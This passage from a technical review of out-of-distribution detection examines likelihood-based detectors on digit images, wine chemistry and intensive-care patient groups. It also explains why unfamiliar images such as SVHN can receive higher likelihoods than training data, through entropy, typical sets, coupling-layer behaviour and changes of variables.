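### Too few pairs of domains

Near-perfect scores with MNIST were common well before 2020. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported a ROC AUC of 0.997 for separating MNIST from grey versions of CIFAR-10, using only the softmax confidence of a small network. That is higher than the GeF+ result, but the 2017 test used different and probably easier out-of-distribution images.

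The result also depends on which dataset the detector is trained on. MNIST images are simple and alike, which favours a likelihood detector trained on them. But *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (2019) found that a density model trained on CIFAR photographs gave higher densities to MNIST digits than to the photographs.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, warn that the outliers used to develop a detector may differ from those that appear in practice. Their evaluation scheme uses one in-distribution dataset, a second dataset of outliers for tuning, and a third dataset of outliers for testing. The likelihood detectors in the digit experiments needed no outliers for training, but the two foreign datasets used to test them are still a small sample of the inputs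 a digit classifier might receive.

Changing images gradually can provide more test cases. Ventola and colleagues rotated MNIST test digits from 0° to 90° in steps of 5°, which shows how far an image must change before its score changes. A circuit that used dropout to estimate its uncertainty responded to smaller rotations than a plain circuit, with the same accuracy. They measured label entropy here too, but the same design would work for p(x).

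Testing on more image datasets would still not show whether the results apply to other kinds of data. For this reason, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) recommended testing detectors on film reviews and tweets as well as MNIST and CIFAR.

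## Training on one subpopulation and testing on another

In the digit experiments, a model could pick out the unfamiliar images by a grey border or a difference in brightness. Splitting a single dataset by a known attribute removes many of these superficial differences. Correia and colleagues ran such a test on wine data and got almost perfect detection. Researchers who held out groups of hospital patients mostly got much worse results.

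### The wine experiment

Cortez, Cerdeira and colleagues (2009) introduced the wine data in *Modeling wine preferences by data mining from physicochemical properties*. The data cover 1,599 red and 4,898 white samples of vinho verde, a wine from northern Portugal. Each sample has 11 laboratory measurements and a quality score from 0 to 10.

Correia and colleagues trained one GeF+ on white wine and another on red wine. They trained the trees in each model to predict whether a wine scored 6 or higher, and used LearnSPN to model the measurements within the larger leaves. They used 70% of the data for training and the rest for testing. They then computed log p(x) for the test wines of both types under both models, and did the same using a KDE with normal kernels. The table gives the ROC AUC for telling the two types apart.

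| Trained on | Unfamiliar type | KDE | GeF+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| White wine | Red | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| Red wine | White | 0.985 | 0.983 |

These differences are too small to rank the two methods. GeF+ is ahead by 0.001 in one row and behind by 0.002 in the other, and the standard error of each AUC is roughly 0.003 with about 1,470 white and 480 red test wines. Still, GeF+ can match a KDE here even though the splits in its trees were selected to predict quality.

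The NeurIPS reviewer who questioned the label-based splits of Correia and colleagues also complained that the outlier experiment covered only one dataset and one competitor, the KDE. The published paper also includes the digit experiment, but the KDE is still the only competitor on wine. The *GeFs* repository has a function that computes log-densities in a single call, so testing more datasets would take little programming.

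### How easily chemistry separates red from white

Winemakers add sulphur dioxide as a preservative, and white wines contain much more of it than reds. Total sulphur dioxide is between 22 and 62 milligrams per litre in the middle half of the reds, and between 108 and 167 in the middle half of the whites. If both types followed normal curves with these quartiles and the observed medians of 38 and 134, a random white would contain more than a random red about 97% of the time. The true figure may be slightly lower because some reds have very high values. The same rough method gives about 84% for free sulphur dioxide alone.

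A density model trained on white wine can't use the measurement quite as well, because its training data don't show which side the unfamiliar wines will be on. Its density falls in both directions from the peak, so a white with unusually high sulphur dioxide can score as low as a red. Under the same assumptions, a normal curve fitted to this one measurement in white wine would have an AUC of about 0.93. GeF+ with all eleven measurements reaches 0.988, so the other ten reduce the share of wrongly ordered pairs from about 7% to 1.2%. Those ten include volatile acidity and chlorides, which tend to be higher in reds, and residual sugar, which tends to be higher in whites.

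A classifier trained on both red and white wines gives a useful reference score. In *Wine Classification*, Tamhane, Li and colleagues predicted a wine's colour from its chemistry with 99.7% accuracy, compared with about 75% for always answering "white". Such a classifier in effect estimates the ratio p(x | red)/p(x | white), whereas a detector trained on white wine estimates only the denominator. Ranking wines by the exact ratio gives the highest possible ROC AUC.

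The reference score helps explain a detector's failure. If even a classifier trained on both groups does little better than guessing, the groups probably overlap so much that no detector could separate them. If the classifier succeeds and the detector fails, the measurements contain enough information to separate the groups, but the density doesn't reflect it. On the wine data both succeed, so the task is easy and can reveal little difference between density models.

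### Designing a split

The test group should be one that a model could mistakenly be applied to in practice. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) recommends testing on patients who fall outside fixed criteria such as age, those who fall outside criteria that can change, such as current treatment, and those with a new or under-represented disease. Hospitals often already exclude some patients from a training set, and a single trained detector can score all of these excluded groups. If too few patients are excluded, researchers can withhold a group from the training data, but they must then train a new detector for each group.

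The inputs normally have to exclude the attribute that defines the split. If colour were an input to a model trained only on white wine, the model could assign any red a probability of zero because of its colour alone, and the test would not measure whether the model can tell the wines apart by their chemistry. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Wine Quality* page lists colour separately from the 11 measurements, so it is easy to leave out.

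Related features can reveal the attribute that separates the two groups even when no input records it directly. Zadorozhny and colleagues treated patients on a ventilator as unfamiliar. No input directly recorded ventilator use, but the inputs included the volume of each breath and the oxygen content of the inhaled air, which are both closely tied to ventilation. This evidence is legitimate if the same features will be available in practice, but it makes the test easier than it sounds.

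Zadorozhny and colleagues also describe a test that deliberately keeps the attribute in the data. They split the data on one feature and score the excluded patients. They then use Shapley values, which divide a score among the features that produced it, to check whether the detector responded to the feature used for the split.

Training in both directions matters because detection can work much better in one direction than in the other. Suppose a measurement has mean 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 3 in group B. Under a normal curve fitted to A, a random member of B has a lower density than a random member of A in 80% of pairs, because B's values are often far from zero. Under a normal curve fitted to B, a random member of A has the lower density in only 20% of pairs, so the detector does worse than guessing. The wine results were nearly the same in both directions,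 but that can't be assumed for other datasets.

A score is less reliable when few inputs are held out. One group in Zadorozhny and colleagues' tests contained four patients, so moving a single patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUC by 0.25. Holding out a very large group leaves little data for training, so poor results may come from the small training set as well as from the difference between the groups.

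Another choice is whether to train on one class or several. The wine experiment trains on one type and holds out another, which gives two results. Ten digits would give 90 such pairs and show how much detection varies between them. Most deployed classifiers train on a mixture of groups, and a held-out group can be harder to detect when the training data are varied than when they come from a single uniform group. Training on one group at a time may therefore make a detector look better in tests than it would be in use.

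### Patients held out by group

*Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data* (2020) held out either emergency or planned hospital admissions and tested whether a model's uncertainty was higher for the held-out group. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, extended this approach to many more groups. Their models used 588 summary statistics of 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose, to predict whether intensive care patients would die in hospital. The data came from MIMIC-III, with 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital, and eICU, with 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States.

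Most of their methods measured uncertainty about the predicted label, but two modelled the inputs. One was an autoencoder, with its reconstruction error as the score. The other was probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA), which fits a normal distribution whose correlations come from a few underlying factors.

Ulmer and colleagues held out groups defined by sex, ethnicity, type of admission or diagnosis. No method convincingly detected any group except newborns, who were available only in MIMIC-III. The autoencoder and PPCA had trouble with many groups, but they avoided the most extreme failures of the label-based methods, which sometimes did far worse than guessing.

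The failures occurred even though the groups differed measurably. Planned admissions in eICU differed from the remaining patients on 81% of the inputs by a standard significance test, a larger share than for the newborns in MIMIC-III. But with many patients, such a test detects even tiny differences. If two groups of 10,000 patients differ by 0.05 standard deviations on some measurement, the result is highly significant, yet ranking patients by that measurement gives an AUC of only 0.51. Testing a whole batch of patients could reveal such a shift, but scoring a single patient can't do so reliably. When Ulmer and colleagues plotted the data in two dimensions, the planned admissions were scattered among the other patients.

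In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) tested more methods on eICU and on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. The table gives ROC AUCs for three of these methods, including a normalising flow.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar patients | Autoencoder | PPCA | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.965 | 0.967 | 1.000 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.874 |
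| Cardiovascular unit, MIMIC-IV | Other units | 0.794 | 0.751 | 0.318 |
| Same-day surgery, MIMIC-IV | Other admissions | 0.631 | 0.614 | 0.440 |
| Caucasian, eICU | Other ethnicities | 0.551 | 0.591 | 0.611 |
| African American, eICU | Other ethnicities | 0.474 | 0.481 | 0.483 |
| Over 70, MIMIC-IV | Younger | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.516 |
| Over 70, eICU | Younger | 0.500 | 0.513 | 0.497 |
| Women, eICU | Men | 0.510 | 0.512 | 0.486 |

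Detection was good when the unfamiliar patients came from a different database, but this may have little to do with the patients themselves. The inputs included how many times staff recorded each measurement, which depends on a hospital's routines, so this feature could play the same role as the black border in the digit experiments. Within a database the scores were much lower, and for age and sex they were mostly close to guessing. Even the autoencoder, which scored 0.794 for the cardiovascular unit, had a false-positive rate of 73% there at a true-positive rate of 95%.

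Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that heavy overlap between the groups may explain the poor results. A classifier trained on both groups would help to check this. They list age, sex and ethnicity among the inputs but don't say whether they removed the attribute that defined each split. If they left it in, the scores near 0.5 would be more troubling, because the detectors would have failed to separate the groups even with that attribute as an input.

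The detectors can flag a gross measurement error while missing a change in the population. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen input variable in the eICU records by 10, the autoencoder and PPCA distinguished the altered records from the originals with AUCs of about 0.8.

Zadorozhny and colleagues got much better results on intensive care patients in Amsterdam, using 56 features. They trained on records from patients' last day in intensive care and scored records from earlier in their stays. The flow detected records from four to five days before discharge almost perfectly. In separate tests, it detected patients on certain heart and blood-pressure drugs with AUCs of up to 0.97 or 0.98, and patients with COVID-19 with an AUC above 0.9. The autoencoder and PPCA reached AUCs above 0.7 on the COVID-19 patients.

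These groups probably stood out because their health or treatment directly affects the measurements, whereas two patients of different sexes can have very similar heart rates and blood tests. The COVID-19 result is harder to interpret because the flow also scored above 0.9 on patients who were only suspected of having the disease. It may have detected severe illness or changes in hospital practice instead of COVID-19.

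The flow was among the best methods on the Amsterdam data, and Zadorozhny and colleagues suggested that flows might be less likely to give unfamiliar inputs higher densities than familiar ones on tabular data than on images. But the flow's AUC was 0.318 on patients from outside the cardiovascular unit, so this can happen on tabular data too.

### New people from a familiar group

Most of these tests split the familiar data at random, so records from the same person or producer can end up in both the training and test sets. A deployed detector will receive records of familiar classes from patients, shops or wine producers that were absent from its training data, so a random split can make detection look easier than it is.

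Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, measured the effect with tabular foundation models, which classify new rows from a set of labelled examples without further training. On six tasks, they kept the unfamiliar test rows fixed and replaced familiar rows from the same sources as the labelled examples with familiar rows from new sources. The ROC AUC of all eight detectors fell by 5 to 16 percentage points, and their ranking changed.

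On a dataset of gestures, the model's median confidence was 0.98 for known classes from familiar sources, 0.76 for a class absent from its training data, and 0.51 for known classes from new sources. A detector based on low confidence would therefore flag the new sources before the new class. Measuring the distance to the labelled examples worked much better on this dataset, with an AUC of 0.867 compared with 0.177 for confidence. However, Wu and colleagues found that distance-based detectors also tend to flag new sources.

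A KDE is likely to have the same weakness, because its density depends on distance from the training examples. The wine data don't identify producers, so we can't check whether the test whites came from the same producers as the training whites. The Amsterdam data contain 58,142 daily records from 15,753 patients. If researchers split such data by day instead of by patient, the detector will have trained on other days from many of the test patients.

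Wu and colleagues use the same idea to build a better reference for familiar inputs. They remove a group of sources from the labelled examples, score its rows against the rest, and repeat for other groups. The resulting scores show how rows of a known class score when they come from a new source. Their detector compares each new row with these scores, and its AUC was 7.4 percentage points higher than that of a nearest-neighbour method tuned to be insensitive to new sources.

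A similar procedure would take little computation for a KDE, since removing a producer only means leaving out its stored examples. A generative forest would have to be retrained for each group left out. For both models, each row must be labeled with its source.

### Whether the classifier errs on the flagged group

A detector is most useful if it flags the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Ulmer and colleagues measured both detection and the accuracy of the mortality predictions, so their results show how closely the two are related. In the table, the AUC measures how well a model ranks patients who died above patients who survived. The ranges leave out one type of neural network that performed badly even on patients like those it was trained on.

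| Patients, with models trained on the rest of MIMIC-III | AUC of mortality predictions | Detected by the density methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test patients | 0.84–0.85 | Not applicable |
| Newborns | 0.34–0.47 | Yes |
| Emergency admissions | 0.71–0.75 | No |
| Planned admissions | 0.86–0.88 | No |
| eICU patients | 0.86–0.88 | Yes |

An alarm would have prevented harm for newborns, because the predictions for them were worse than guessing. Predictions for emergency admissions were clearly worse than usual, but the detectors gave no useful warning. Ulmer and colleagues point out that such a decline could go unnoticed for a long time in practice. Part of the decline may come from the amount of training data, since emergency patients make up 87% of the dataset, which left only 13% for training.

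The eICU patients show the opposite problem. They were easy to recognise as coming from another database, but the model predicted outcomes as well for them as for ordinary test patients. Refusing to make predictions for them would have discarded good predictions.

The inputs that a density model flags are not always the ones a predictor gets wrong, because p(x) describes only the measurements. An unusual number of temperature readings, for example, can greatly lower p(x) but have little effect on a patient's risk of death. The relationship between the measurements and the outcome can also change while the measurements look ordinary.

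*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found that the drop in accuracy on shifted data was correlated with the change in how common each label was. A detector that uses only the inputs doesn't measure this change directly. In Ulmer and colleagues' data, mortality was similar in MIMIC-III (13.2%) and eICU (12.5%), which may be one reason the predictions transferred so well.

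For wine, flagging the unfamiliar type seems more justified. In *Deep into The Domain Shift* (2023), a small neural network trained on white wine explained only 13% of the variation in the quality of reds, and when trained on reds it explained 7% of the variation in the quality of whites. Quality is hard to predict from these measurements even within one type, though, so the change of type may not be the only reason the predictions were poor.

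A model can also make less certain predictions on unfamiliar inputs instead of making none. *Density-Regression* (2024) trained such a model on red wine data and tested it on white wine data. Its accuracy and uncertainty estimates were competitive with those of an ensemble of neural networks and better than those of the other baselines.

### When the flagged group is a minority

A density-based detector can flag members of a minority more often just because there are fewer of them. Suppose 95% of the training data come from one group and 5% from another, and the two groups follow normal distributions of the same shape over 11 features, with no overlap. A typical member of the minority has a density 19 times lower than an equally typical member of the majority. If the threshold flags 5% of all inputs, it flags about 4% of the majority and 21% of the minority. This happens even if the model's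 density is exactly right and the minority was fully represented in training.

Zadorozhny and colleagues warn of this problem for rare classes, such as patients with an uncommon outcome, and recommend monitoring the scores of under-represented classes when comparing density models. They reject fitting a separate density to each class because the detector would first have to predict the patient's class. A generative classifier could avoid this step by computing p(x|y) for every class and flagging an input only if all of these densities are low. This would correct for rarity because it ignores how common each class is, but the density of a rare class would still be estimated from few examples and might be inaccurate.

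A detector with a modest AUC can still flag one group about twice as often as another. The flow trained on Caucasian patients in eICU had an AUC of 0.611 for patients of other ethnicities, which is poor as detection. If the scores of both groups followed normal curves with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5% of the Caucasian patients would flag about 11% of the others. A hospital that looked only at the AUC might miss this difference and conclude that ethnicity barely affects who is flagged.

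Whether a higher alarm rate is unfair depends partly on how well the classifier works for the group and what happens after an alarm. If its predictions for the group are unreliable, sending those cases to a doctor protects the patients, and failing to flag them could do more harm. If the predictions are reliable, the alarms cause delays and extra checks for no benefit. Wu and colleagues give the example of an online marketplace where the detector mistakes a new seller's ordinary product for one from an unknown category.

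Developers can check for this by comparing alarm rates and prediction errors across groups, including errors on cases the system would have refused. Accuracy on accepted cases alone can be misleading, because a system that refuses a fifth of a minority's cases may look equally accurate for everyone while being much less useful to that minority.

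## Why unfamiliar inputs can receive high likelihood

Likelihood detectors rely on the assumption that inputs from another source have lower densities than familiar ones. This assumption failed for the flow trained on cardiovascular patients. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues had already found a more extreme reversal with image datasets that people can easily tell apart.

### The CIFAR-10 and SVHN reversal

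Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, then scored SVHN images of house numbers. They also trained Glow on Fashion-MNIST images of clothing and scored MNIST digits. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood in bits per value, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

| Trained on | New images from the same dataset | Unfamiliar images |
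|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value is about 3,300 bits per image. A typical SVHN house-number image therefore had a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. The whole histogram of SVHN scores was shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few outliers could not explain the gap.

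When trained on CelebA (photographs of celebrities) or ImageNet, Glow also gave SVHN higher likelihoods than the training data. An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder showed the same reversal on both pairs in the table. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the gap was present throughout Glow's training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models left the gap almost unchanged.

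The reversal disappears when the datasets swap roles. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) and *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) report ROC AUCs in both directions. The diffusion model in the last row generates images by gradually removing noise.

| Model | CIFAR-10, then SVHN | SVHN, then CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST, then MNIST | MNIST, then Fashion-MNIST |
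|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealNVP, Kirichenko and colleagues | 0.060 | 0.984 | 0.108 | 0.9999 |
| Glow, Kirichenko and colleagues | 0.055 | 0.991 | 0.133 | 0.9996 |
| Flow, Kamkari and colleagues | 0.063 | 0.987 | 0.073 | 1.000 |
| Diffusion model, Kamkari and colleagues | 0.064 | 0.996 | 0.240 | 0.996 |

Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would raise an AUC of 0.06 to 0.94. But it would lower an AUC of 0.98 to 0.02 when the unfamiliar inputs receive low likelihoods, and a developer usually doesn't know which kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

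Likelihood can also fail on data other than images. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) reports that likelihood separated familiar from unfamiliar genetic sequences with an AUC of only 0.626. The proportion of the bases G and C in a sequence affected its likelihood, whether or not the sequence was familiar.

### Simple data can outscore familiar data

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, trace the reversal to a standard identity. Suppose a model has density p and we score data from another distribution with density q. The average log-density is the integral of q log p. Adding and subtracting the integral of q log q gives

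E_q[log p(x)] = ∫ q log q dx − ∫ q log(q/p) dx = −H(q) − KL(q‖p).

The entropy H(q) is the average of −log q and measures how varied the data are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) measures how badly p fits the data. It is zero if p and q are identical and positive otherwise. A dataset that the model fits badly can therefore still have a high average log-likelihood if its entropy is low enough.

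A standard normal model with one feature has log-density −0.919 − x²/2, so data with mean 0 and standard deviation s have an average log-density of −0.919 − s²/2.

| Standard deviation of the data | Entropy | KL divergence from the model | Average log p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (familiar) | 1.419 | 0 | −1.419 |
| 0.1 (unfamiliar) | −0.884 | 1.808 | −0.924 |

The model matches the distribution of the familiar data exactly, but the unfamiliar data have a higher average log-likelihood because they stay near the model's peak. If we instead fit the model to the data with standard deviation 0.1, those data have an average log-likelihood of 0.884, and the more varied data average −48.6. The same asymmetry appears in the image experiments.

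The Glow results allow a rough version of this calculation for real images. A Glow model trained on SVHN needed 2.057 bits per value for new SVHN images, while the model trained on CIFAR-10 needed 2.389. Training on CIFAR-10 instead of SVHN therefore added only about 0.33 bits per value. But SVHN images are so much simpler that the SVHN model needed 1.41 fewer bits per value for them than the CIFAR-10 model needed for CIFAR-10 images. Subtracting 0.33 from 1.41 gives the observed gap of about 1.08 bits per value.

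Nalisnick and colleagues gave a similar explanation based on pixel variance. SVHN has roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance in all three colour channels, so they say it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For a version of Glow that stretches space equally for every input, a second-order approximation predicts that SVHN will receive higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 whatever the model's parameters. The approximation is crude and assumes equal means, but two other results are consistent with it. Reducing the contrast of images raised their likelihood, and a uniform grey image needed only 0.589 bits per value under the CIFAR-10 model.

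### High density with almost no probability

A higher average log-density doesn't by itself mean that most unfamiliar inputs outscore most familiar ones, but Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show when it does. If the average is higher by μ for unfamiliar inputs, and the variances of the log-densities for the two groups sum to σ², then by Chebyshev's inequality a random unfamiliar input outscores a random familiar one with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ².

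With 784 independent features, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the standard normal model gives its own samples an average log-density of −1,112, with a standard deviation of about 20. Data with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 in every feature average −724 and hardly vary. Because the averages differ by 388, the probability that one of these inputs receives a higher likelihood than a sample from the model is at least 99.7%, and the true probability is much closer to 1.

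The model's density is highest at the centre, where every feature is 0 and the log-density is −720. But its samples almost never fall near the centre. Each feature adds 1 on average to a sample's squared distance from the centre, so samples lie about √784 = 28 units away. All points within 14 units have log-densities above −819, far higher than that of any sample we could expect to see. This region holds less than 1 part in 10¹⁰⁸ of the probability because its volume is so small compared with the space further out.

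Nearly all samples therefore fall in a shell, which is the typical set of this distribution. For a single input, we can define it as the points where

|log p(x) + H(p)| ≤ ε.

Since H(p) is 1,112 here, a margin of ε = 60 covers log-densities from −1,172 to −1,052, a range that includes over 99% of samples. The centre has the highest density but is outside the typical set.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) applies this idea to the image results. A model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images that look like SVHN, even though it assigns SVHN images higher likelihoods. SVHN's house numbers could therefore lie in a region of high density but negligible probability, like the centre of the normal distribution. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same mismatch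 between the typical set and the region of highest density.

On this account, inputs with unusually high likelihood should also be flagged, as they are in typicality tests. But an input whose likelihood is in the normal range may still be unfamiliar. Suppose half of the 784 features have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other half 1.41. The average squared value is still 1, so the average log-density is again −1,112, even though the data look nothing like the model's samples.

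### Complexity and local detail

Serrà and colleagues compared likelihoods across 12 image datasets instead of one pair at a time. Under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, images of a single colour had the highest likelihoods, followed by three sets of grey images with large black backgrounds. Random noise had the lowest, followed by traffic signs and a varied set of photographs. The table gives the AUCs for detecting some of these datasets using low likelihood as the criterion.

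| Unfamiliar images | ROC AUC under Glow trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 0.024 |
| MNIST | 0.001 |
| SVHN | 0.083 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 |
| Random noise | 1.000 |

Serrà and colleagues varied complexity on its own by dividing noise images into blocks and replacing each block with its average colour. As the blocks grew from 1 pixel to the whole 32 × 32 image, the likelihood rose steadily. They also measured each image's complexity as the number of bits a standard compression program needed to store it. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this number and the log-likelihood was below −0.9. Ranking the images from smallest to largest compressed file would have given almost the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest likelihood.

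An image's complexity is close to an entropy for that single image, because a model's negative log-likelihood in base 2 is the number of bits an ideal compressor based on that model would need to encode the image. The experiments therefore support the entropy explanation, but they don't show why the model fits unfamiliar images so well.

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for that explanation inside the flow. A coupling layer, the basic unit of RealNVP and Glow, leaves one part of the image unchanged and uses it to transform the rest:

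y = (x + t) × exp(s),

where x is a value to transform, and a neural network computes the shift t and the scale s from the unchanged part. Each s is added to the log-density, so training rewards large scales. But a large scale also magnifies x + t, and the final density is low if the output is far from zero. The layer can only afford a large s where −t predicts x accurately. If the prediction is off by 0.01, a scale factor of 100 brings the output to 1 and adds log 100 = 4.6 to the log-density. If it is off by 0.1, the factor can be only 10 for the same output, which adds 2.3.

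A pixel is easiest to predict from its neighbours, which usually have similar colours. A flow trained on clothing can do this for handwritten digits too, since a pixel surrounded by black is probably black in either dataset. Large areas of one colour are especially predictable. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the layers also pass information to one another. When each layer had access to only half of the image, an early layer encoded one half within the other, and a later layer decoded it. This worked on digits, which were absent from the flow's training data.

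One experiment tested this explanation by narrowing the network inside each coupling layer so that it could no longer copy local detail. In the model trained on Fashion-MNIST, this lowered the likelihood of MNIST digits below that of clothing, which stayed about the same. In the model trained on CelebA, it reduced the problem, but SVHN images still received slightly higher likelihoods than faces. The ranking therefore depends partly on the model's architecture, so the datasets' entropies cannot fully explain it.

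In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the pixels with 1,792 features from an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The AUC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.06 to 0.73, and the other pairings among CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA were almost perfectly separable. So a large number of features is not enough to cause the reversal. But the classifier had learned from labelled photographs, which gave this detector information the original flow lacked.

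### Whether the model or the true density is at fault

Under the typical-set explanation, the true CIFAR-10 distribution can have high density at images of house numbers. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, consider this implausible because they would not expect to draw a house number from that distribution even with infinitely many samples. If they are right, the true density at these images is zero, so a perfect model would detect all of them, and the high likelihoods come from errors in the trained model.

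They also point out that letting the two distributions overlap has odd consequences. No detector could be perfect, and a wrong model could detect unfamiliar inputs better than a correct one. If p is the familiar density and q the unfamiliar one, a model with density proportional to p/q would detect unfamiliar inputs at least as well as the true density p, despite being wrong about the data.

These consequences are a good reason to doubt that animals and house numbers overlap, but the same consequences are ordinary for subpopulations. A 69-year-old patient and a 71-year-old can have identical blood tests, and no detector can use those tests to tell such patients apart. Even a perfect density could therefore fail for the hospital groups.

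A very small error in a model can give unfamiliar inputs a higher likelihood than familiar ones. Suppose a model mixes the correct standard normal distribution over 784 features with a narrow bump far from the data, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each feature, and gives the bump 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the probability. The average log-likelihood of the training data changes by only about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and in practice the model will never generate a sample from the bump. The average log-density of inputs in the bump would be 693 if the bump had all the probability. Its weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ lowers this by 230, to 463, which is still far above the average of −1,112 for familiar inputs.

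Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar points, another density matches the first on every training example and is arbitrarily high at the unfamiliar points. Both densities score equally on the training objective, so the architecture and the training method determine which one the model comes closer to. In *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019) draw the related conclusion that many different models can explain the same training data, and that a single trained model cannot be used to tell where the others would give different results.

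A model may also be too simple to fit the data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which the best-fitting normal curve peaks at 0, although values near 0 are very rare in the data. This happens, for instance, if half the values are close to −1 and half are close to 1.

Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that the image datasets probably don't overlap, but they object to attributing the high likelihoods to poor fit. Their flow trained on Fashion-MNIST assigned notably lower likelihoods to its own generated images than to MNIST digits. The model's density is by definition correct for its own samples, so unfamiliar inputs can receive higher likelihoods even when the density is correct. This doesn't show that the model fits the original data well, however, because the high density around the digits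 may itself result from an imperfect fit to the clothing images.

One geometric explanation uses the local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which data can vary around a given point. For example, familiar data might form a thin sheet in three-dimensional space, with a spread of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third, while unfamiliar data form a thread, with a spread of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two. If a model gives the thread only 0.1% of the probability and the sheet the rest, the density at the thread's centre is still about 10 times that at the sheet's centre, because the thread occupies much less volume.

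This also explains the asymmetry. Simple images vary in fewer directions, so a model can give them a high density while assigning them almost no total probability. If it gave more complex images a high density, that density would cover a larger volume and add up to a noticeable share of the probability, so the model would generate such images. As further support, Kamkari and colleagues found that combining the likelihood with an estimate of the local dimension separated the datasets much better than using the likelihood alone.

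The geometric explanation also requires an error in the model, because the thin region it describes would have no probability under the true distribution. The location of the error matters more than its size, and Kirichenko and colleagues' account of local detail helps explain why the error occurs on other natural images. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists typical sets, estimation error and low-level features as separate explanations.

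### A correct density can rank inputs differently in other units

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, set aside errors in the model altogether. They argue that a detector with unlimited data should reach the same verdict however we choose to record the input, as long as no information is lost. Likelihood detectors don't meet this standard. If z = f(x) is the new way of recording a feature x, the density becomes

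p(z) = p(x) / |dz/dx|.

Where f stretches the scale, the density falls, and where f squeezes it, the density rises.

Suppose the logarithm of some compound's concentration in wine follows a standard normal distribution. One laboratory records the concentration c and another records log c. The derivative of log c is 1/c, so the density of log c is c times the density of c.

| Concentration | Density of c | Density of log c |
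|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.546 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.157 | 0.314 |

The first laboratory's detector ranks the wine at 2 as more unusual than the wine at 0.2, and the second laboratory's detector ranks them the other way round, even though both densities are exactly right and describe the same wines. Taking logarithms is routine in data preparation, so a developer could reverse such a ranking without noticing.

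Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible change of variables can change the ranking of inputs by density to almost anything. Suppose a single feature x has a positive density p(x), and s(x) is any continuous score that stays above some positive number. If z is the integral of p/s up to x, then dz/dx = p(x)/s(x), and dividing p(x) by this gives s(x) as the new density. With many features, changing one of them in this way is enough. They also prove that, for any two points in data with at least two features, some invertible change of variables swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Requiring the data to follow a standard distribution therefore doesn't remove the problem.

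Even in the usual coordinates, density can be a misleading guide to what is unusual. In another example from the same paper, almost all pixels are shades of black, spread evenly over a volume of 1,000, and about one pixel in a thousand is white, within a volume of 1. The two groups have the same density, so the detector flags neither. It flags a rarer dark grey instead, although a person looking at the picture would notice the white pixels.

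If the true density of unfamiliar inputs is zero, it stays zero in any coordinates, so the objection does not apply. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight normally distributed noise makes the density of every dataset positive everywhere, so the supports need not be separate. That is correct, but it may matter little for house numbers. If the nearest possible CIFAR-10 image is 10 units from a house-number image and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the distance alone lowers the log-density by 10²/(2 × 0.01²) = 500,000. Only an extremely uneven change of coordinates would reverse that.

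The objection is more serious where familiar and unfamiliar inputs have similar densities, as with many tabular subpopulations.

### Circuits, forests and kernel density estimators

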